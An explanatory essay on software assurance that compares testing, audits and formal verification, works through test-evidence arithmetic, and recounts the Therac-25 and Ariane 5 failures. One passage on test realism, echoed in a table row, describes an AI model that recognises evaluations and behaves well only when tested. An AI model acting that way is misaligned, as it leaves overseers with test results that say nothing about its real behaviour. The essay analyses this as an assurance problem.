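# Testing, audits or formal verification: what AI regulators and developers choose after a failure

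## The three kinds of assurance and the choice a failure forces

Software assurance means finding good grounds to believe that a program will do its job and not cause harm. Engineers have three main ways to do this. They can test the program by running it and observing what happens. They can have outsiders audit it, along with the records and working habits of the organisation that built it. Or they can write a mathematical proof that the program meets an exact description of its task, and have a computer check the proof. Nearly all software gets some testing, and much of it gets nothing else. Audits are common where money, personal data or lives are at stake. Proof is still mostly limited to a few areas, such as aircraft controls, cryptography and the innermost layers of operating systems.

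After a crash, a leak of customer records or harm caused by an AI model, someone has to decide what would make a repeat less likely. Testing, audits and formal verification differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish. Engineers, lawyers and AI companies use several of the terms in different senses, so the terms need defining first.

### Testing, audits and proofs

Testing is running a system on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A tester places orders of 49.99, 50.00 and 50.01 euros and checks the delivery charge on each. If the 50.00 order has a delivery charge, the programmer probably wrote "more than" where the shop meant "at least". Tests of AI models are usually called evaluations. Someone gives the model a set of tasks or questions and scores the answers.

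Testers pick inputs they have thought of, so they may miss a fault triggered by one that nobody thought of. In fuzzing, a machine generates the inputs. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency team, describes it as feeding a program random or deliberately malformed data to find bugs and security holes. On the shop's order form, a fuzzer would run around the clock, trying negative quantities, names ten thousand letters long and scrambled currency symbols, and log every crash. Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, OSS-Fuzz, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, as Kilian and Ingram report in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026). Even with a huge number of inputs, fuzzing is still testing, because each run shows only how the program handles the input it used.

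An audit is an examination of a system, its records or its developer's practices against stated criteria, by someone who did not build the system. The same shop takes card payments, so an outside assessor may read its access logs, ask the staff how they handle refunds, and compare the findings with the card industry's security rules. The assessor does not need to look at the code that works out delivery charges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of this sort for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would use non-public material to examine the models, the computing hardware and the way the company makes safety decisions. The proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage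 and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. One example is in preview versions of Windows, in a library of encryption routines called SymCrypt. Part of the library implements ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. One ML-KEM routine transforms a list of 256 numbers, each between 0 and 3328. The number of possible lists has 902 digits, so a tester could try only some of them. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that the engineers instead proved that the routine gives the same result as the formula in the official standard for every well-formed list. Lean, a program for checking proofs, validated the proof. Lean checks every proof in the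 same way, so it matters less that AI agents wrote many of SymCrypt's proofs.

The theorem is only as good as the specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Microsoft's engineers translated the published standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a cryptographer can compare the two, and then ran the translation on official test data to catch copying mistakes. Even a project built around proof therefore uses testing and outside standards, and Microsoft calls testing and auditing "essential". Other aims are much harder to specify. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a range from the rule that an autonomous car never exceeds the speed limit to the notion that "bad things do not happen". The speed rule only requires comparing two numbers at each moment, but someone has to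 define the "bad things" before anyone can prove a theorem about them.

A proof about a whole program is too large to handle in one piece, so software tools break it into small statements called proof obligations, each of which must be proved before the program counts as verified. *The B method for programmers (part 2)* (2010), a tutorial on one way of developing programs together with their proofs, takes a short program that decides whether a row of true-or-false values contains at least *n* trues. The software generated 69 obligations for it. The last is to show that the program's answer matches the specification when its loop stops. The specification calls for "yes" exactly when the whole row contains at least *n* trues, while the loop keeps a provisional answer as it moves along the row, which is "yes" exactly when the number of trues so far equals *n*. Most programmers would accept without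 a written argument that the two answers match at the end, but the proof checker requires an explicit proof of this and of the other 68 obligations.

A proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions hold. These cover the hardware, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the surroundings in which the system runs, and the accuracy of the specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs apart. The proof assumes that the processor works as modelled, and it leaves out about 340 lines of low-level code on one family of processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. Faults can still occur in the code left out, and the developers reviewed the low-level parts by hand. They still see the list as an advantage, because a sceptic can concentrate on a few small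 pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

Formal verification is one of a group of mathematical techniques, called formal methods, for specifying and analysing systems. Some of these techniques are so ordinary that programmers hardly notice them. Brookings, an American think tank, gives the example of type checks in common programming languages, which stop a programmer from, say, adding a date to a name.

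A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can draw on tests, audits and proofs. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes its three parts as claims, evidence, and the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. In one of Rushby's examples, designers add an automatic system to detect and put out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold, then have to consider how that system might fail and what new dangers it creates. A developer who writes a safety case has some freedom to choose methods. Under the older approach, the developer follows a published standard that lists the required reviews, tests and documents, and the argument that the list is sufficient usually goes unrecorded.

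### Two meanings of "verification"

Verification often means proof in computer science, but in AI policy it nearly always means an outsider checking a company's claims. Brundage and colleagues define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. An auditor would check such a figure against logs and hardware records.

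Legislators also use "verification" to mean an audit. A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May would require large AI developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report whether the developer had kept to its own published safety framework, whether its redactions were proper, and whether its public statements agreed with the verifier's findings. The verifier could do all of this with documents and interviews, without a mathematical proof. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, and the law firm Cooley (2026) describes that law as a step from disclosure to "third-party verification". California has a law on "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. A headline about the independent verification of an AI model therefore does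 not imply that anyone has proved anything about the model mathematically.

Even when people use "verified" to mean proved, the word doesn't specify what they proved. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a presentation on seL4, Andronick warns that the term is overloaded. Teams will call a program verified whether they have shown only that it never divides by zero or that everything it can do agrees with its specification. It helps to ask which property they proved, and on what assumptions.

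### Who decides, and with how much force

The developer usually responds first, because only it can change the program within days. A regulator may then change its requirements for the whole industry. The two partly share the decision. In American aviation, for example, Rushby writes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which regulations and special conditions apply to a new aircraft, and the manufacturer proposes how to show that the aircraft meets them.

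Large customers can require assurance by contract. Military buyers have done much to sustain formal verification. Brookings traces interest in formal methods to the 1970s, when the American defence community wanted assurance that human judgement alone could not give. Brundage and colleagues want governments to promote audits in the same way, by requiring them when public bodies buy AI. They also expect insurers to play a part, though some exclude harm from AI altogether because they cannot price it. An insurer that required audit results before offering cover would in effect be setting a rule without legislation.

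Standards committees work more slowly. The guidelines for aircraft software, known as DO-178B, date from 1992. Work on supplements to update them began in March 2005, and the result appeared in January 2012. Courts act last, deciding after the harm whether the developer had taken enough care. Under the Californian law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to a recognised standard is relevant in a suit over harm from an AI system but does not settle the case.

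Whoever decides must also settle how strong the demand should be. Nearly all rules on proof either permit it, recommend it, accept it in place of testing, or make it mandatory. International standards have fixed words for three of these. According to KANBrief (2015), a German newsletter on standards and safety at work, "may" permits, "should" recommends, and "shall" requires. A developer can ignore every "should" and still comply with the standard, but this carries some risk, because a judge might later decide that the developer knew of the recommendation and ought to have followed it.

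Aviation engineers speak of "certification credit" when the authority agrees that a proof achieves the purpose of a required test and lets the developer drop the test. Such a rule doesn't require proof, but it lets a developer who uses proof save the cost of the tests it replaces. Where a rule merely permits or recommends proof, the developer pays for the proof and all the tests. Credit has been difficult to get, partly because a test can serve purposes that no one wrote down. Rushby's example is a demanding DO-178B rule that tests derived from the written requirements must exercise the branches of the code. Besides making testing thorough, this rule forces the developer to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement accounts for. A proof that replaced only the thorough testing would lose the other two benefits.

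Only the mandatory step is a proof-based requirement, meaning a rule or contract that obliges a developer to supply formal verification. Audits can be placed on the same scale. California's law does not require them, but the Illinois law does for large developers of the most capable models. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) knew of no other US AI law that required a third-party audit.

### Five questions for each failure

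Failures in aircraft, medical devices, processors and chatbots have little in common on the surface. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. What failed?
2. What did the investigators recommend?
3. What changed in the rules, or in practice?
4. Did anyone require proof?
5. Why, or why not?

The first question is hard to answer because people define an incident differently. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or could have caused it, through its own behaviour or a fault. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "critical safety incidents" for AI differently. It includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even though they can be stolen while the model is working perfectly, and it leaves out most everyday errors. Recommendations and changes need separate questions because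 investigators can seldom compel anyone to act, and a developer may adopt a remedy that no investigator proposed. The last question asks for the reason behind a decision, which is often missing from the record and then has to be inferred from the costs, the available tools and the rules in force at the time.

Each kind of evidence has gaps. Theory can establish what a method is able to show, but not what people will choose after an accident. Case histories give the reasons and the sequence of events, though mostly for failures bad enough to bring in investigators. The text of a standard records the committee's decision but rarely the debate. Experiments and measurements can compare tested software with proved software, but teams that attempt proof may be unusually careful to begin with. Surveys and studies of many failures guard against reading too much into one famous case, but they give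 less detail. For AI, much of the record of the 2025 and 2026 incidents comes from the developers themselves, and the laws are so recent that their effects are hard to judge. On whether proof could ever be required of AI systems, the evidence is mainly expert argument. Even aviation, with its decades of experience, is not well documented. The companies do not publish their internal data, Rushby notes, so outsiders learn how well the methods work mainly when something goes wrong and a report comes out.

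## What tests, audits and proofs can establish in principle

Some limits of testing, audits and proof follow from logic and arithmetic, so outsiders can work them out without company data. The main limit of testing comes from a short calculation.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester tries *n* inputs picked independently from the same stream. All *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If they do, the tester can reject any value of *p* that gave this result less than a 5% chance. The borderline value solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3% after 100 successful runs with no failures, and about 0.3% after 1,000.

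The 3/*n* rule also works for hours of operation. In civil aviation, a common limit for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft just met the limit, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The limit officially excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini think is unreasonable when engineers put numbers on every other risk.

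Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000, but such systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten.

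Butler and Finelli also found that running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system spends most of its time waiting for input. If a program receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, testers can run the required number of inputs in 16 days. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get them wrong.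 Testing can't easily rule out this correlation. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than independence implies, and a century of testing would probably still not reveal one.

Butler and Finelli conclude that at very low failure rates, no experiment can show whether majority voting or formal verification works better. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate from less reliable systems or use arguments that don't depend on experiment.

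Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it even odds of lasting another *t* hours. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to watch it run that long first. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable software exists. For years, American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people knew the switches were this reliable only because many copies had been in service for a long time.

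### Driverless cars and the need for realistic tests

Cars need far less testing than aircraft, because human drivers set a much lower standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the American record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. But it is optimistic to assume that there would be no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so testers can learn a good deal about those from a few million miles.

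Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's lower figure, but Waymo drove those miles on public streets, so most of the evidence came too late to justify releasing the taxis. The mileage is also still too low to judge fatal crashes separately. The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in five metropolitan areas, and the American car insurers' research institute's own study found 81% fewer per mile.

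*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. No one would develop an autonomous car without taking many precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. The objection is fair, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

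All these figures assume that the tests resemble use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The tester's main difficulty is usually predicting what users will do. Ordinary programs tend to handle test inputs and real inputs alike, but there have been exceptions. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test.

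An AI model that recognises tests breaks the assumption in the same way, even if no one programmed it to. Suppose a model recognises 99 out of 100 tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 30,000 tests, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. Those 300 support an upper limit of one in 100 on its rate of bad behaviour, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 unrecognised tests would support. The tester usually doesn't know what share the model recognised. If it recognised them all, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

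### One line of code, four checks

A binary search finds a target in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. Two variables, *low* and *high*, mark the ends of the part still to be searched, and the program computes the middle as (*low* + *high*)/2.

Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 1.6 billion, their sum of 3.1 billion is too large, and in a language such as Java it wraps round to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, instead of the correct midpoint, 1.55 billion. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the program stops with an error.

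This happened in real software. The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in a well-known textbook and then tested it, but a fault in it went unnoticed for two decades (Bloch 2006, *Extra, Extra*). Bloch had heard Bentley lecture on how hard this program is to write, yet he put the same fault into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

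Tests of the whole search would almost certainly miss the fault, because only a list of more than a billion entries triggers it, and such a list was unthinkable when Bentley was writing. A tester who tried the midpoint line alone with very large numbers would find the fault immediately. A fuzzer that picked both positions at random from the full range would too, because about half of all pairs would overflow. Such inputs are good for finding faults because they are so unlike those in real use, but for the same reason they can't be used to estimate how often the program will fail in service.

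A reviewer reads the line, recognises the usual formula for an average, and probably moves on, as readers of the textbook did for twenty years. A checklist that includes "can this sum overflow?" would make the reviewer much more likely to catch the error.

A proof succeeds for ideal integers, which have no maximum. If *low* is at most *high*, their sum lies between twice *low* and twice *high*, so half the sum lies between *low* and *high*. This argument is valid, but it doesn't cover the computer's integers, which have a maximum.

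A proof over machine integers must also show that *low* + *high* never exceeds 2,147,483,647. The program guarantees only that each number stays below the length of the list, so the proof fails at this line. A good tool will also produce a pair of values whose sum exceeds that limit. The programmer can then limit the list to about 1.07 billion entries, or compute the middle as *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2. With this formula, no intermediate result is larger than *high*, so the proof succeeds.

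Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. A proof that used fixed-size integers, like those on a real machine, would have caught this fault, so the problem lay more in Bentley's assumption than in proof as a method. But someone has to notice that an assumption matters, and running the program on a real machine can reveal it. Bloch's own repair for C and C++ also assumed behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee, and a reader had to correct it two years later.

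### The dispute over program proof

Computer scientists had argued about such gaps long before Bloch's discovery. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) disputed the idea that proofs could make programs trustworthy as they do theorems. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and find mistakes in the process. They thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them for pleasure or build on them. They also didn't expect specifications to help much, since a real system's specification could be as long and as changeable as the program.

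A program called a proof checker can check a proof instead of a person. It doesn't make mistakes from boredom, and it can check the whole proof again after every change. People then need to read only the specification and the assumptions, but they also have to trust the checker, and checkers contain faults too. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that better techniques would greatly reduce errors in proofs, and SymCrypt's use of one checker for all its proofs is an improvement of that kind. The complaint about specifications is harder to answer. A short standard for an encryption routine is easy to compare with its formal version, while a specification for an entire office suite would be enormous, and users would disagree about what to include.

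The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do. Logic can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. Ten verification researchers replied in an angry joint letter that people in the field had long known this and did not claim otherwise. As they understood it, a proof relates a program to a model of the machine, and engineers need separate evidence that the model fits.

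Fetzer was right that a proof about a model of a computer cannot guarantee how the physical machine will behave. Such a proof can still be useful, although the title of his paper, "Program Verification: The Very Idea", suggests otherwise. Bridge builders also rely on calculations about models of steel. Littlewood and Strigini see one relevant difference, which is that a bridge builder can allow for errors in the model by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, while software has no general equivalent of this safety margin.

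Whether a proof holds for the finished product depends largely on whether its assumptions about the specification, the compiler and the processor are true. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, adds the easily overlooked assumption that nobody has changed the design since the proof. Each assumption needs its own check, and some checks, such as those on the compiler, can themselves be proofs. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind from the start.

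Rushby describes a way to combine the uncertain value of a proof with the limited value of tests. Software is "perfect" in this sense if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Perfect software doesn't fail, so the probability of failure is at most the probability that the software is imperfect, multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and typically ask for tests showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If regulators accepted that a proof or other careful work had reduced the chance of imperfection to one in ten, about 300 such tests would support the same overall figure.

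The one-in-ten figure is the weak point because it is a judgement about the specification and the assumptions as much as about the proof. Unlike nuclear certification, aircraft certification relies entirely on avoiding imperfection. Rushby doubts that this achieves anything near one in a billion. The most demanding level of DO-178B may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000, and the enormous amount of testing that aircraft also undergo may explain much of their good record.

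### What auditors can and cannot detect

No test or proof of a program can show whether its developer reported all the test results, or whether a manager overruled engineers who wanted to delay a release. An auditor can find this out, but only with enough access. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI models still rely on public information and public products, which rarely show under what conditions a company ran an evaluation or whether it held back bad results. Companies that do let assessors see their files usually have a large say in the timing and scope of the assessment and in what the assessor may publish.

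Auditors, like testers, work from samples, so the same arithmetic applies. An auditor who picks 60 entries at random from an access log and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the entries are violations. The auditor can't draw that conclusion if the company chose the 60 entries.

Even an accurate report on a developer's methods is only indirect evidence about the product. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* previous uses. An observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of failure may be acceptable for an online shop, but it is far too high for an aircraft.

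It is hard to find auditors who are both independent of a company and familiar with its systems. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers do much of the checking of American aircraft software. Rushby notes the argument for this arrangement, which is that insiders know the system better than any visitor could and that the FAA gets far more people this way. The arrangement also seems likely to encourage leniency. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. These measures would not fully remove the conflict of interest, because the company being audited normally pays the auditor.

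Organisations can also treat tests and audits as a formality. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on Michael Power's work on auditing to describe organisations that carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing risk. In one of their examples, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. An auditor who checked only whether the bank ran stress tests could have marked that requirement as met. Safety cases can become a formality too. Rushby reports that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

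Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Developers constantly adjust AI models and the software around them, so Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions expire once those conditions are no longer met.

### Accidents without a faulty component

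Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on accidents, argues that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. On this view, which Kroll and colleagues apply to AI, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, so tests, audits and proofs that check the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

Suppose a driverless taxi's drive system reports "stopped" after the car has stood still for five seconds. The door system unlocks the doors whenever it receives that report, so that passengers can get out. The developers have proved that both programs meet their specifications. When the taxi waits at a red light in the middle lane, the doors unlock and a child steps out into traffic.

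More proofs about either program would not have helped, but a proof about the whole taxi might have, if someone had written down the rule that the doors stay locked except at the kerb. The objection therefore shows only that someone has to think of the danger before proof can help. Tests and audits have the same limit, although a tester who rides in the taxi for a day may notice the problem without having anticipated it.

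Experience in aviation supports Leveson. Rushby writes that essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because dangerous situations often arise from unexpected interactions between systems that engineers had thought separate. Rushby proposes using formal methods earlier, on the requirements for the whole system, where there are too many combinations of events for people to check by hand. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the organisation, for example on critics with the standing to stop a project. They still consider it necessary to check the components, so their position is compatible with Rushby's. The two differ mainly over where additional work would help most.

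The table sets common causes of failure against what each method can do about them.

| Cause of failure | Testing | Audit or outside review | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error that common inputs trigger | Usually finds it | May find it, if the reviewer reads the code | Finds it, if the specification covers the behaviour |
| Coding error that only rare inputs trigger, such as the midpoint overflow | Finds it only if a person or a fuzzer tries such an input | Finds it only if the reviewer knows what to look for | Finds it, if the proof uses the machine's own arithmetic |
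| Wrong or missing requirement | Realistic trials may expose it | Experts who know the real conditions have a good chance | Exposes contradictions, but not a danger that nobody wrote down |
| Harmful interaction between correct components | Trials of the whole system may expose it | An analysis of the whole system may expose it | Finds it only if someone has stated the right rule for the whole system |
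| Compiler or processor that departs from its model | Tests on the real machine may expose it | Little chance | Misses it, unless the proof extends to that part |
| AI model that behaves differently under test | Unreliable | Records of real use may expose it | Possible in principle, but very hard for neural networks |
| Hidden results or skipped procedures | Cannot find it | Can find it, given independence and full access | Cannot find it |
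| Change after approval | Needs new tests | Needs a new audit or continuous monitoring | Needs a new run of the proof, and sometimes a new proof |

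## Case histories: failures that led to more testing, review and oversight

In theory, a proof can find rare coding errors that testers and reviewers miss, but people do not necessarily turn to proof after such an error has done harm. Detailed records exist of four failures between 1985 and 2024, involving a radiation machine, a rocket, an airliner and a security program. A proof of the code could have caught the fault in at least two of them, yet nobody with authority over these systems required one.

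### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

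The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing routines from older machines.

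The fault behind two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, depended on typing speed. An operator who had entered the wrong treatment could move the cursor back up and correct it while the machine set its magnets, which took about eight seconds and several stages. The program should have checked for corrections throughout, but it stopped after the first stage, so a later correction changed the screen and the turntable but not the beam. Only a practised operator could make the whole correction within eight seconds, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist explained that the typing had to be fast.

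The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause, closer to the overflow in Bentley's binary search. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. A setup routine added one to this variable on each of its several hundred passes. The variable occupied a single byte, so after 255 it returned to zero, and on every 256th pass the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes. Leveson and Turner report that the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

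A proof that the strong beam never comes on unless the target is in place could have caught both faults. For Yakima, the proof would have had to use one-byte arithmetic. For Tyler, it would have had to cover several tasks running at once and changing the same memory, which greatly increases the number of possible sequences of events. In the 1980s that would have been a research project. AECL was also far from having a specification to prove the software against. A reviewer at the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained of an apparent lack of software specifications and a software test plan. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

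After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told clinics to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over the switch. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of correction. It also asked for a documented test plan, and AECL answered that no single plan existed because its staff had tested hardware and software together over many years. A company manager had told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but under questioning this turned out to mean hours of use. When the company finally submitted test results, they seemed to show that the correction did not work, because a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

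After Yakima, the FDA stopped relying on software fixes. According to Leveson and Turner, the agency admitted in an internal memo of February 1987 that it could not find every way in which the program might fail. The FDA now required a hardware lock on the turntable, and AECL added a circuit that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. Routine treatment stopped until August. In a paper that year, Ed Miller of the FDA explained that hospitals and the factory had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident, so testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depends on a keystroke at a precise moment. He concluded that designers had to prevent a catastrophe even when the software failed.

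Miller's point about testing could equally support a demand for proof, but a hardware lock enforces the same rule the proof would have established and also works against faults nobody has thought of. The Therac-20 in Chicago, which had the same editing fault, provided good evidence for this. Whenever new students practised on it, their odd typing blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, but the protective circuits kept the beam off.

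The users worried that nobody independent had evaluated the software, and they asked for more outside review than they got. AECL's manager replied that an independent evaluation "might not be possible", refused access to the source code, and mentioned two outside experts but could not name them. The FDA did make its approval depend on an independent safety analysis. Nine months after Tyler, AECL still had not installed the planned changes that its own quality manager said would have prevented the Yakima overdose.

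Leveson and Turner note that the FDA later extended its reporting system and guidelines to cover software. A 1996 regulation then required checks on a device's design to include software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate. It lets manufacturers choose their methods and does not require formal proof. The preference for hardware locks lasted less well. In *The Therac-25*, her thirty-year retrospective, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

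### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one conversion between number formats.

Two identical computers, one of them a backup, measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer. On this flight the value exceeded 32,767, the largest that integer could hold. The program had no instructions for handling the error, so the computer shut down, as its specification required for any error. The backup, running the same software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier. The main flight computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

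The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small. This reasoning was wrong on Ariane 5 for the variable that failed. The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it when a countdown stopped at the last moment.

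A proof that used Ariane 4's range of speeds would have succeeded, and Ariane 5 would still have crashed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program multiplies the speed by 200 and stores the result as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. If the speed never exceeds 100 units, the result is at most 20,000 and fits. If the speed can reach 300, the result can reach 60,000 and does not fit. A proof would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to expose this fault, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave that trajectory out of the specification. The second flaw was in the specification itself, which told the computer to shut down. A proof would not have caught this flaw, because it only checks that code meets its specification.

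The same omission affected the tests. Engineers could have exposed the fault by putting the real unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory, but nobody did because the specification did not ask for it. Simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the two units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board adds that the partners had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. It also counts the reviews as a contributory factor, since the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the reused software.

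ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists fourteen measures. The programme was to switch off the unneeded calculation after lift-off, test the complete system with realistic data, write the trajectory into specifications, and keep sensors sending their best estimate after an error. Reviews were to include outsiders, who should judge the substance of an argument instead of checking for sign-off. The list also includes a review of all flight software to identify every implicit assumption and verify the range of values each variable can take, but it does not mention proof.

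Abstract interpretation can automate much of this range checking. A static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it, tracks the range of values each variable can take and raises an alarm if a result might not fit. It catches every possible error of the kinds it covers, so a run without alarms proves that such errors cannot occur, provided the stated assumptions about the inputs hold. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* (Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that the French research institute INRIA developed such a tool around 1993, engineers scaled it up for Ariane 5's code, and the company Polyspace turned it into a product. *Static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013) cites the Ariane 5 fault as one that Polyspace detected. In 2009 the rocket's software developer, Astrium, still used the tool on all its critical software.

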